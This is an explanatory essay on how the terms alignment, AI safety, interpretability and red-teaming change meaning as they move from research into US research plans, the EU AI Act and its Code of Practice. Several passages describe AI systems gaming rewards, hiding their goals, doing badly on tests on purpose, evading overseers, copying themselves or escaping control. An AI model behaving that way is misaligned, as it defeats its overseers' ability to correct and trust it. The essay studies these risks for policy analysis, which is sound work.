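# How the terms of AI alignment research change meaning in policy documents, hearings and opinion articles

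## What do the terms mean in research, and who carries them into policy?

Governments, legislators and journalists now use the terms alignment, AI safety, interpretability and red-teaming when they discuss the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers and security specialists used them first, mostly with narrower meanings. Their policy history begins in 2016, when the White House held workshops on AI, asked the public for advice and, in October, published the report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Since then, officials in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have written the terms into plans, orders and laws, often with meanings that differ from those used in research.

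It is hard to judge how far these four terms have changed in meaning, because their first users had not fully settled what any of them meant by the time officials began using them.

### Alignment

The worry behind the word "alignment" is that a machine may do exactly what its designers specified and still not do what they wanted. Soares and Fallenstein, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of very advanced AI, gave the word a technical sense in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They were writing about smarter-than-human systems, which nobody had built, and called such a system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". On their account, the system has to pursue the goals it is given, someone has to specify formally which goals are beneficial, and the system has to cooperate when its programmers correct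 it, since their first version will contain mistakes.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a later MIRI agenda, has the clearest example, in which a team asks an advanced system for a plan to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. One plan rents computers and searches efficiently through possible remedies. Another spreads robotic laboratories that experiment very fast and badly damage the biosphere. Either plan might produce the cure, and the instruction does not distinguish between them. More intelligence does not help, because a program rewarded for its score in a video game will exploit any glitch that raises the score, and a more intelligent program finds more glitches. In *The AI Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky (2016) reduced the difficulty to a very simple task, asking whether anyone could get an arbitrarily powerful agent to move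 one strawberry onto a plate safely.

Researchers already used "alignment" somewhat loosely. Alignment is a relation, as Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out in *Position*, so a definition has to specify what is being aligned and to what. Soares and Fallenstein wrote of alignment with human interests, and Taylor and colleagues of alignment with the interests of "the operators". In 2016 letters to the White House, excerpted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), Ian Goodfellow of the AI company OpenAI hoped for systems aligned with "their users' values", and Stephen Smith, writing for the researchers' association AAAI, added society to the users. Operators, users and society can want different things. Jha and colleagues now count three meanings in the research literature (doing assigned tasks reliably, fitting society's values, and not seizing control from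 people), and the beginnings of that split are visible in the 2016 documents.

### Safety

The usual reference point for "AI safety" is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It is about accidents, which it defines as "unintended and harmful behavior" that results from poor design. It sets out five research problems and illustrates each with a robot that cleans an office.

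- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to get its job done.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for an office free of mess, so it switches off its own vision and finds none.
- Scalable oversight: it should bin sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object. People know what they want here and can't afford to check it often.
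- Safe exploration: it should try out new ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop into a power socket.
- Robustness to distributional shift: what it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor, and it should notice the difference.

These problems overlap with alignment. The main difference is that Amodei and colleagues wanted problems people could study by running experiments with the systems of 2016. They thought talk of superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best humans in nearly every field) tended to become speculative and imprecise.

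"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes accident risk as "often referred to as 'AI safety' in public discussions", so the term was already in public use when the paper gave it a tighter meaning. Near the end, the paper lists privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related topics that other researchers were pursuing. The line between those topics and the paper's own subject is not very clear. A hiring program that discriminates although nobody meant it to seems to fit the paper's subject of unintended and harmful behavior caused by poor design, yet fairness is on the separate list.

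Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, define AI safety research as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This would remove the line between safety research and work on harms such as bias or privacy violations. They think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but they also collect evidence that the same researchers often work with a narrower definition, in which safety is about catastrophic risk from future systems and bias or privacy is marginal.

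### Interpretability

The people who build a neural network (the kind of program behind most current AI) choose how it learns, but not what it learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the attempt to find out what a model has learned and what causes its behaviour, which takes more than watching what it produces. In one early line of work, researchers inspected single units inside networks that process text and found some that tracked quotation marks or the length of a line.

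*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells a medical case in which a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients as safer if they also had asthma. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, these patients would have received less of the treatment that was keeping them alive. Testing the model's accuracy on past records would not have caught this problem, so someone had to look at what the model had learned.

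Lipton's main finding was that interpretability had "no formal technical meaning". Some researchers used it for knowledge of how a model works. Others used it for explanations after the fact, which may not show how the model works. For example, a diagnosis program that displays similar past cases gives a doctor useful information without showing how it reached its answer. Safety researchers today mostly use the term for the study of how a model works, and many add "mechanistic" to make that clear. This hasn't helped much. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four uses of the adjective within the field. The strictest requires a claim about causes, a looser one covers any study of a model's internals, and the other two are labels for communities of researchers.

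### Red-teaming

Red-teaming is the oldest of the four terms and originated outside AI. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that the US military was using the name by the 1960s, when a red team modelled how the Soviet Union would behave and a blue team represented the United States. Computer security specialists later adopted the practice. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a red team as a group authorised to "emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities" against an organisation's defences. In a typical exercise, the group plays an outside attacker and tries to exploit weaknesses in a company's information systems under realistic conditions, and the defenders learn from the attacks that succeed.

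In this usage, a red team reasons as a particular enemy would, while an auditor checks a system against a list. But the military meaning was never precise. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the practice in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) and defined red teams broadly enough to include devil's advocates, who argue against a plan and need not attack anything.

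### From the paper to the newspaper

A research term usually reaches the public in stages. It appears in a paper, and then a think tank explains it in a primer or a company's researchers explain it in a briefing. Agency staff put it into a draft, the draft becomes a law, an order or a speech, and journalists report on that. The stages can overlap or happen in a different order, as the public origin of "AI safety" shows. Nearly the whole sequence can be traced in 2016, with names and dates.

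*Concrete Problems* came out in June. On 27 June its first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at a technical workshop at Carnegie Mellon University. The programme also lists Ed Felten of the White House science office and an official from IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder (Carnegie Mellon University, *Recorded Sessions*, 2016). The White House co-sponsored a public workshop there the next day. The organisers' example of a safety problem, a self-driving vehicle in a highway construction zone on a rainy night, was more ordinary than anything in the MIRI papers (Carnegie Mellon University, 2016). The letters to the White House followed, and then in October the report, which discussed the paper's open problems. That same month President Obama answered questions from *Wired* about AI risk and spoke of people like Elon Musk, "who are concerned about the superintelligent machine", the framing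 that Amodei and colleagues had tried to get away from.

The letters show how early a term's meaning can change. Alex Kozak, writing for X, a sister company of Google, endorsed the five problems and explained each in a few words. He described scalable oversight as creating systems "independent enough not to need constant supervision". Amodei and colleagues had asked how a machine could do the right thing when people can check little of its work, whereas Kozak made the machine's independence the goal. The two can coincide, since a robot that behaves well with little feedback needs less supervision, but an official who read only Kozak's letter could count a system that nobody checks as a success. Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute kept human oversight as the standard when he described the problem to the same readers, writing that algorithms should behave "as if under close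 human oversight" even when they act with more autonomy.

Kozak probably didn't mean to distort the term. The people who carry a term from research into policy use it for different purposes. An analyst at a think tank, for example, has to sort a large literature for officials who will not read it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology did this with a definition quoted by Harding and Kirk-Giannini, which says that AI safety research looks for the causes of "unintended behavior" and develops tools so that systems "work safely and reliably". Unlike the 2016 definition of an accident, it omits "harmful" and includes "reliably", so it also covers systems that merely work badly. That is arguably an improvement for an official deciding what research to fund.

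Agency staff need something they can tell others to do and later check. Standards bodies need wording that many documents can share, so they copy from each other. The entry for "red team" in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* matches NIST's almost word for word, except that the "security posture" under attack has become a "cybersecurity posture", which excludes a team that tests the locks on a building.

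Witnesses have only a few minutes or pages to address an audience without the background. MIRI's letter to the White House therefore compared alignment to designing tax codes, which people follow exactly, with results no legislator intended. It also quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell on King Midas, who got what he asked for. Both comparisons convey the gap between instruction and intention, but much less of the idea that a system following an instruction might be smarter than the person who wrote it. Journalists need a story that readers recognise. Sven Koenig, writing to the White House for a professional society's AI group, complained that the media relied on science fiction and on celebrities with no expertise.

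### Four kinds of change

The changes of meaning come in four kinds.

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Widening | The term comes to cover more | Red-teaming grows from playing an adversary to a general search for flaws, in a US executive order of 2023 |
| Narrowing | The term comes to cover less | AI safety shrinks to catastrophic risk from future systems, a habit that Harding and Kirk-Giannini criticise |
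| Substitution | The word stays and the thing changes | Scalable oversight turns from making the most of scarce human checks into doing without them, in the letter from X |
| Relabelling | The word changes and the thing stays | Taylor and colleagues treat distributional shift as "inductive ambiguity identification" and call the underlying challenge the same |

Real cases do not always fit one category. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", and the flaws include discriminatory outputs. Under this definition, teams using adversarial methods do the work "most often", so testing without those methods can also count. One may call this widening, because the old exercise still fits the new definition, but it is closer to substitution if the adversary was the whole point of the exercise.

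Researchers define a term to mark off a problem they can work on, while legislators define it to settle who owes which duty, so the best wording for one purpose can be useless for the other. A legislator who copied the 2016 definition of an accident into a safety law would leave out anyone who deliberately uses a well-designed system to hurt people. Similarly, a government that worries about discriminatory outputs has little use for a test based only on what a foreign army or a burglar would do.

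So the better criticism of the order comes from Feffer and colleagues, who argue that its definition of red-teaming is too incomplete for regulation. They suspect that red-teaming, described this way, is "better suited to rallying than to rule-making". The definition leaves open which risks to look for, who besides the developer should take part and with what resources, how to record and report the results, and whether red-teaming is enough on its own. A company could not tell from the definition whether it had complied.

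A shift in meaning misleads when someone proves a claim under one meaning and someone else relies on it under another. Jha and colleagues give the example of chatbots that invent facts. If alignment means doing the task well, inventing fewer facts counts as progress in alignment. A researcher who fears that AI will take control may find the same improvement unwelcome, because it makes a possibly hostile system more competent. An official who hears only that alignment has improved cannot tell which meaning is intended.

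## What did US research plans take from the technical papers between 2016 and 2023?

The US government published a national plan for AI research in October 2016 and revised it in June 2019 and May 2023. The National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies, produced the first edition, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). All three editions have a chapter called "Ensure the Safety and Security of AI Systems", which is Strategy 4. The later editions started from the 2016 text, so a comparison shows which sentences officials kept, moved or dropped.

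The plan sets priorities for federal research money (about $1.1 billion for unclassified AI work in 2015) but leaves each agency to choose its own agenda, so a term can appear in the plan without anyone funding the research it refers to.

### The plan of 2016

Strategy 4 gives four reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe. They work in environments too complex to test exhaustively, they may keep learning after release, their safety depends partly on how people respond to them, and they are vulnerable to "goal misspecification". This term means that the goals programmers give a system may differ from the ones they intended, because human goals are hard to turn into computer instructions. The plan's one-sentence explanation of this problem accurately describes the basic worry behind alignment research.

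Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which the plan cites, had analysed the problem in more detail. A proof about a system's behaviour shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A system with such a proof can still go wrong, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. Their example of a wrong ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which repeatedly empties its dirt container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt. The requirement should have been a clean floor. Proof can't catch this kind of error, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against. The plan's complex environments correspond roughly to a false φ, and its misspecified goals to a wrong ψ.

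For its list of four reasons, the plan cites a March 2015 presentation on the Pentagon's roadmap for autonomous systems, given fifteen months before *Concrete Problems* came out. *Concrete Problems* appears a few lines further down, in a footnote with three other papers, in support of a general call for more investment. The chapter names none of the paper's five problems. *Concrete Problems* did describe side effects and reward hacking as mechanisms that produce "wrong objective functions", which is close to goal misspecification, but the plan's list could have read the same without the paper.

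The influence of research is much clearer at the end of the chapter, in a subsection called "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". It is only two sentences long. The first explains that AI systems may eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which the software itself, rather than a programmer, makes substantial changes to its own code. The second asks for research on four safeguards:

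- Self-monitoring architectures, which check that a system still behaves consistently with its designers' original goals.
- Confinement strategies, which keep a system shut in while people evaluate it.
- Value learning, in which a system infers what its users value or intend, so that nobody has to write it all down.
- Value frameworks that are "provably resistant to self-modification", meaning that the system's values stay fixed while it rewrites the rest of itself.

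*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) is the closest match among the works in the footnote. It surveys proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs at or above the human level in many fields. Sotala and Yampolskiy count confinement among the most promising proposals for the medium term and value learning among those for the long term. They also give reasons, which the plan leaves out. Self-improvement helps with almost any goal, so a system might improve itself even if its designers never intended that. Writing values down is risky because existing moral theories are too simple. A machine told to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible might alter their brains so that they want whatever is easiest to supply.

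The word "provably" in the fourth safeguard requires a proof, but the plan doesn't mention a serious difficulty in getting one. A program that rewrites itself would need assurance that its successor reasons correctly, and the successor reasons in much the same way as the program does. Russell and colleagues point out that a sufficiently powerful formal system can't provide this assurance in the obvious way, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

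The 2016 plan also does not define "value-alignment". The first safeguard protects the designers' goals and the third is about the users' goals, so the plan leaves open whose goals count. Strategy 3, the chapter on ethics, uses "align" in another sense, calling for design methods that "align with ethical, legal, and social principles". It supports this with a quotation from Russell and colleagues about the need to decide what good behaviour means in each field of use. In their paper, that passage comes immediately after the vacuum cleaner example, in a discussion of systems that meet their formal requirements and still misbehave. The paper treats choosing the right values and specifying them correctly as parts of one problem. The 2016 plan put choosing values under ethics and specifying them under safety, and both later editions kept that division.

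### The companion report and the letters

The National Science and Technology Council released *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) alongside the plan. This second document dealt with policy more broadly, and judged that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that human-level general AI was at least decades away, and that in the near to medium term the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. As the best preparation, it recommended dealing with existing security, privacy and safety risks while investing in research on longer-term capabilities.

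This argument is reasonable if the same policies suit both cases, but the report doesn't examine any policies to show that they do. Spending on confinement looks like an exception, since it matters far more if a system might one day outwit its testers. Still, the two documents are consistent, because superintelligence was meant to have little effect on rules, and the plan made some room for it in research.

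The report also quotes the five problems of *Concrete Problems* in full, but a paragraph later it sums them up in a question: "how can we give intelligent machines common sense?" That summary suits the robot that puts a wet mop into a power socket, but it describes reward hacking badly. A robot that covers its camera to avoid seeing a mess may understand its surroundings well. The fault is in what its designers reward, and a robot with more common sense might just hide the mess better. A reader who remembered only the summary would mistake reward hacking for a lack of common sense and expect it to fade as machines became more capable, whereas MIRI's researchers expected it to get worse.

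The White House received 161 responses to its request for advice. Because MIRI was one of the respondents, its selection of excerpts is better evidence of the range of opinions than of how common each one was.

Some respondents had offered the government a research agenda. Nick Bostrom proposed four "shovel ready" topics: scalable oversight, interruptibility (a system having no incentive to resist people stopping it), reward hacking and value learning. Of these, Strategy 4 names only value learning. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, listed eighteen topics for more funding, and the plan took up a few. The closest match in wording is with the letter from Nate Soares of MIRI, whose warning that "the programmed goals may not match the intended goals" is nearly the plan's account of goal misspecification. The officials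 who wrote the plan drew on the responses, so they may have borrowed the phrase, although their footnote credits the Pentagon presentation. The idea was probably common enough by then to have reached them from several sources.

Other respondents thought the subject was a distraction. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI assume a machine can become sentient. But the worry in Soares's letter was that systems might pursue their programmed goals "all too well", which doesn't require consciousness. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wanted doomsday scenarios left to "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". Not everyone in industry was dismissive, though. Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that an AGI has "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

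Stephen Smith of AAAI took a middle position. He reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, but he also asked the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering. The companion report came closer to his position in Recommendation 19, which calls on AI and safety professionals to work towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering" but attaches no federal funding. The Carnegie Mellon workshop had also discussed this theme.

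MIRI, whose researchers feared superintelligence, called the result "very promising" and the policy recommendations on AGI reasonable. Soares had advised against broad regulation and asked for technical research instead. The two documents roughly matched that advice, at least on paper.

### The update of 2019

The Trump administration asked for comments on the plan in September 2018. It received nearly 50 responses, none of which called for removing any strategy. The second edition, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), puts new text at the front of each chapter and reprints the old text below it.

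The later plans kept the value-alignment subsection and the entry on goal misspecification word for word. They also kept the footnote to the four papers, in which the editors corrected the names of Sotala and Yampolskiy.

The new text in front reports that people now understand better how AI systems can "do the wrong thing, learn the wrong thing, or reveal the wrong thing". It illustrates these failures with adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a system), data poisoning (corrupted training data) and model inversion (extracting private information from a model). All three are attacks, whereas the vacuum cleaner goes wrong without an attacker. The text groups these failures under "AI safety and security" and does not separate the two.

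A sidebar on what agencies had done for Strategy 4 since 2016 fits the same pattern. It describes three programmes by the intelligence and defence research agencies, IARPA and DARPA, to protect AI against attacks. It also mentions the transport department's guidance on automated vehicles and a Defense Department commitment to "leading in military ethics and AI safety". It doesn't mention value learning, confinement or self-modifying software. The sidebar gives examples rather than full accounts, so some agency may have paid for such work. But if it was meant to show that the government had acted on the chapter, it included no examples of work on value alignment.

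One new passage resembles alignment research. It calls for methods to make the "creation, evaluation, deployment, and containment of AI" safe and secure, and to keep pace with the capability of the systems. It also says that the goals of human designers should define what counts as a safe objective. "Containment" is close to the 2016 term "confinement". The passage cites no research and does not use the word "alignment", so only readers who already know the field would recognise the connection.

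### The rewriting of 2023

The Biden administration's edition, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), merges old and new material into one text. Strategy 4 now fills two pages. The update drops the value-alignment subsection and the entry on goal misspecification.

The chapter does define safety and security, taking its definitions from the report of a workshop held by the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Safety is "mitigating against a system producing new harm" and security is "monitoring a system's integrity". The previous two editions did not distinguish the words, so any distinction is useful, but this one has problems. "New harm" seems to exclude a system that continues an old injustice, for example by repeating an employer's past discrimination, yet the chapter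 includes bias among its safety and security concerns. The definition of security also covers only monitoring a system's integrity, while most of the section on security is about protecting it.

The 2019 edition of the plan warned that "safety by design" might suggest that safety was a matter for designers alone, when it needed attention throughout a system's life. The 2023 edition cites the earlier editions for the same point about the whole life of a system, but concludes that "Safety by Design" must therefore be an important part of the research portfolio.

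Alignment now appears in two places. By the chapter's own definitions, a system that harms people by pursuing the wrong goal is a safety problem. But under "Securing AI", the plan lists how to measure "goal alignment" as an open question about AI security, just before protection against adversarial attack. It cites the 2020 report of a federal workshop on AI and cybersecurity, so the phrase and its security context may simply have come from that report.

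There is a case for putting it in the section on securing AI. In 2016 Andrew Critch of MIRI told the White House that value alignment called for a "security mindset", the habit of searching creatively for ways a system might fail, as cybersecurity teams do when they try to break into their own systems. But Critch was concerned with guarding against the machine's own cleverness, while the section is about outsiders who poison data, manipulate inputs or compromise software tools, and it recommends red-teaming against some of these attacks. A developer could follow all its advice and still build a system that pursues the wrong goal.

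The other place is the ethics chapter, which recommends research on "values-aligned" design. The values include equity, fairness, privacy and autonomy, and designers should consider several at once because they can conflict. This is the ethical sense of "align" from 2016, now supported by a research field called values in design. The chapter's notes also cite an OpenAI paper on adapting language models with "values-targeted" training data, in support of research to reduce harmful and biased outputs. A safety researcher might well call this work alignment because it changes how a model behaves, but the plan places it under ethics.

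Strategy 4 covers the older worry in one paragraph. It begins with "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", whether through self-modifying AI or other means. Sotala and Yampolskiy use "existential risk" to mean a risk that threatens human extinction. The paragraph then mentions the risk of depending on AI in every part of life, and specification gaming, in which a system meets its numerical requirements without doing the task, as in the earlier vacuum cleaner example. Listing specification gaming among long-term risks is odd, because Amodei and colleagues had chosen reward hacking, which is nearly the same thing, as a problem that people could study with the systems of 2016. The paragraph has no references, and it ends by noting that these risks are hard to quantify and need more research.

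| | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-alignment subsection | Two sentences, four safeguards | Same text | Gone |
| Systems with the wrong goal | "Goal misspecification", one of four main challenges | Same text | "Specification gaming", a long-term risk |
| "Alignment" in Strategy 4 | Part of long-term safety | Same text | An open question in AI security |
| "Align" in the ethics chapter | Design that fits law and ethics | Same text | "Values-aligned" design |
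| Existential risk in Strategy 4 | Not named | Not named | Named, with no proposed methods |
| The four safety papers | In a footnote to Strategy 4 | Same footnote | Not in the notes to Strategy 4 |

Most of the text that the plans copied exactly came from earlier plans. The papers contributed a few technical phrases and a footnote, and the phrases lasted as long as officials reprinted the old text. When officials rewrote it in 2023, they worked from workshop reports and government documents, and the term "alignment" moved to where it appeared in those sources. The text shows no sign that anyone decided to redefine the term.

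The 2023 edition dropped the four safeguards listed in 2016 and 2019 and didn't replace them with anything newer. There may have been a good reason to drop them, since they suited an imagined machine with explicit goals that rewrites its own code, and the leading systems of 2023 were language models that had learned their behaviour from data. The section on building safe AI proposes formal verification, new programming languages, and better ways of testing large systems made of many parts. These could all help to show that a system meets its requirements, but they do much less to show that the requirements are the right ones, which is the problem the vacuum cleaner example illustrates. The 2023 edition states the danger more clearly than the earlier editions, but it gives an official who wants to fund alignment research no topics to fund, whereas the earlier editions gave four.

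## What does "alignment" mean in laws and official documents?

European legislators put "alignment" into a law while US officials were moving the word from one chapter of a research plan to another. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies the word to AI models in two passages, with a different meaning in each. The three meanings that Jha and colleagues find in the research literature make the difference easier to see.

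| Meaning | What is aligned | To what | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that a developer can measure on a task | The developer's intentions | A chatbot invents a fact |
| Social judiciousness | A system in the setting where people use it | A moral or social standard from outside | A recommender system keeps people watching and polarises them |
| Takeover avoidance | The outcome that a future, very capable system works towards | Any goal that does not lead it to seize control | A system hides its goal until nobody can interfere |

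Debates about alignment tend to be about whose values should count. Jha and colleagues think disagreement over what to align matters just as much. The recommender system in the table may do exactly what its designers wanted, in which case an engineer who inspects only the software will find nothing to fix.

Their definitions are too broad in places. Under task reliability, a system is misaligned if its outputs fall short of the best possible "in at least one respect", which would make almost every system misaligned. Under takeover avoidance, it is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world", and a recommender system that maximises clicks could meet that description without posing any risk of takeover. The surrounding discussion makes clear that they mean systems that are smarter than people and have a reason to conceal their goals.

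### How following instructions became alignment

Of these meanings, takeover avoidance was the first to be called "AI alignment", around 2016. Task reliability became a common meaning later, with language models. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, had learned only to predict the next word of text from the internet, and it did not follow instructions. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by a safety researcher, describes how users who wanted the French for "apple" typed a short list of fruit with their French names and let the model continue it. The model could already translate, but it did not tend to do so when asked.

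Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried to give a language model that tendency in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), usually known as the InstructGPT paper. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers and then ranked the model's answers from best to worst. The researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings and used its predictions as a reward to train the first model further. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

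"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" described untruthful, toxic or unhelpful models as "not aligned with their users". Jha and colleagues treat this as perhaps the most notable statement of task reliability for language models, although "toxic" also brings in a social standard. "Users" was also slightly inaccurate because, as the paper acknowledged, the model learned the preferences of 40 contractors who were following OpenAI's instructions.

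*Alignment vs. Safety* objects to this use of the word because getting a model to do what people want differs from getting it to *want* to do so. A model can fail at a task because it doesn't know how. In the older sense of "alignment", that failure is no evidence of misalignment, and success is only weak evidence of alignment.

### When one meaning works against another

Jha and colleagues argue that some measures serve one meaning of alignment and harm another. Their main example is reducing how often chatbots invent facts, or "hallucinate". This makes a model more reliable, and also more socially judicious because it spreads less misinformation. But it can worry someone who fears an AI takeover, because a model with a better grasp of the facts may also better understand its own situation, including whether anyone is testing it. If its goals are bad, it could use that knowledge to get past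 its overseers or to do badly on a test on purpose.

This is because some people fear social harms and others fear an AI takeover. Many social harms come from incompetent systems, as when a policing program learns a shallow association from biased records, but a takeover would require a competent one.

The example shows that a conflict is possible, but not that it is common. Jha and colleagues made no measurements, and they leave to future research how often reducing hallucination also makes models better at scheming. The answer probably depends on the method. For example, a developer can reduce invented facts by training a model to admit when it doesn't know something, which need not teach it anything about its overseers.

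Two of their other examples are easier to accept. The recommender system that maximises clicks meets its developer's standard but not society's. Training a model so that its written reasoning never looks objectionable may please users but also teach the model "to hide its intent".

Jha and colleagues accept that some safety methods, such as removing harmful material from training data, help on all three counts. They are less sure about outside testing, because somebody has to decide what the testers look for. A regulator worried about discrimination could end up paying for a test of whether a model can copy itself.

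### The AI Act

The recitals of an EU law are numbered explanations that come before its articles. The European Commission's text of *Recital 110* lists the dangers that "international approaches" have identified in general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The list begins with "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This phrase, which legislators did not coin, also appears in the Bletchley Declaration that governments signed at a British summit in November 2023.

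"Human intent" suggests performing tasks reliably, while "control" suggests preventing a takeover, and the rest of the list favours the second reading. It has separate entries for models that copy themselves and for models that cause "harmful bias and discrimination". Discrimination would have belonged under alignment if the legislators had understood the term as agreement with society's values. The European Commission's published questions and answers paraphrase the recital as "unintended issues of control over autonomous general-purpose AI models" and omit the word "alignment", apparently without losing any meaning.

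The recital doesn't specify whose intent counts. A model that helps a terrorist build a weapon is following the terrorist's intent. The recital covers that case separately with the word "misuse", so alignment with human intent was not meant to be sufficient on its own.

The second passage is in *Annex XI*, which covers documentation. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy, providers of models with "systemic risk" (in practice, the most advanced ones) must describe their adversarial testing and any "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Alignment here is a step in making the model, as it was for Ouyang and colleagues, so a provider can truthfully report that it carried out alignment without claiming that the model is aligned with anything.

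The meaning of "alignment" changes within this one law. In the recital, it is a relation between a model and what people intend, and people may lose control if it fails. In the annex, it is a technique. Both uses are normal in the research literature, and a specialist would probably not notice the change.

The same annex comes closer to the original problem in a passage that doesn't use the word "alignment". Its first section, which doesn't apply only to the most advanced models, requires a description of "what the model is designed to optimise for". For the robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt and collects it again, an accurate description would be "dirt collected", and an attentive official could spot the mistake.

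The annex also has more legal force than the recital. Recitals "do not bind on their own", according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the Act's 2026 amendments, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. So the recital, which uses "alignment" in a sense closer to that of the 2016 research, creates no duties.

### The Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how companies can comply. Independent experts wrote it, and Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the work on its safety chapter. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and a board of member states have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI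 and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed.

The Code separates problems that the Act groups together. Its appendix on the sources of systemic risk lists "propensities", meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it is able to do. "Misalignment with human intent" and "misalignment with human values" are separate entries, and the example given for the second is disregard for fundamental rights. Hallucination, discriminatory bias and "lack of performance reliability" also have their own entries. Misalignment with intent is therefore narrower than what Jha and colleagues call task reliability, because a model that merely performs badly falls under a different entry.

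Loss of control is on a separate list of four risks that every signatory must analyse, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. The Code defines it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and names misalignment with human intent or values as one possible cause. It makes sense to treat the two separately, because a model can be misaligned without threatening anyone's control over it, and people could lose control for other reasons.

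Discrimination is not one of the four compulsory risks. A company that has signed must consider it when drawing up its own list of further risks, but may conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk for the model in question. Misalignment with human values is therefore guaranteed attention only where it could contribute to one of the four compulsory risks.

The glossary has entries for "deception", "near miss" and "including", but not for "alignment". This omission matters most when signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each compulsory risk, they must set measurable tiers and say what they will do when a model reaches each one. They must define the tiers by a model's capabilities and "may additionally" use its propensities. A company can therefore define its tiers by capabilities alone and leave out misalignment. This may be realistic, since a capability is easier to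 measure than a propensity, especially if a model behaves differently when tested. The chapter does require evaluators to reduce the chance that a model deceives them.

The Code's reporting rules come closest to a working definition of alignment. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report that contains a "model specification". This must set out the principles the model is intended to follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything). Officials can use this document to compare a model's behaviour with its developer's stated intentions.

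The Code doesn't say how detailed a model specification must be. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, infers an answer from the specification's purpose, which he takes to be helping the AI Office judge whether a company's safeguards suit the risks. On his reading, a specification needs every detail that could significantly affect a systemic risk. For example, a rule against helping people obtain biological weapons is too vague because it leaves open whether the model may give general facts about them.

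Conflicts between principles are harder to cover. The version of OpenAI's specification that Chan examined has more than 30 principles, which makes over 400 pairs that might conflict. Chan argues that companies need to address only the conflicts that matter for systemic risk, such as the one between being honest and withholding dangerous information.

He also points out that an earlier version of the constitution for Claude, Anthropic's model, had no principles on how independently the model should act, even though this affects the risk of loss of control. A model could have followed that document perfectly and still posed that risk. A specification gives alignment a definite target, but the company decides what the specification includes.

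### What would an auditor check?

Jha and colleagues cite the AI Act to show why the three meanings matter outside research. They argue that the Act does not distinguish between them when it discusses auditing, so policymakers who mandate "alignment audits" have no clear basis for choosing methods. Testing a model for demographic bias, for example, is very different work from testing whether it can copy itself.

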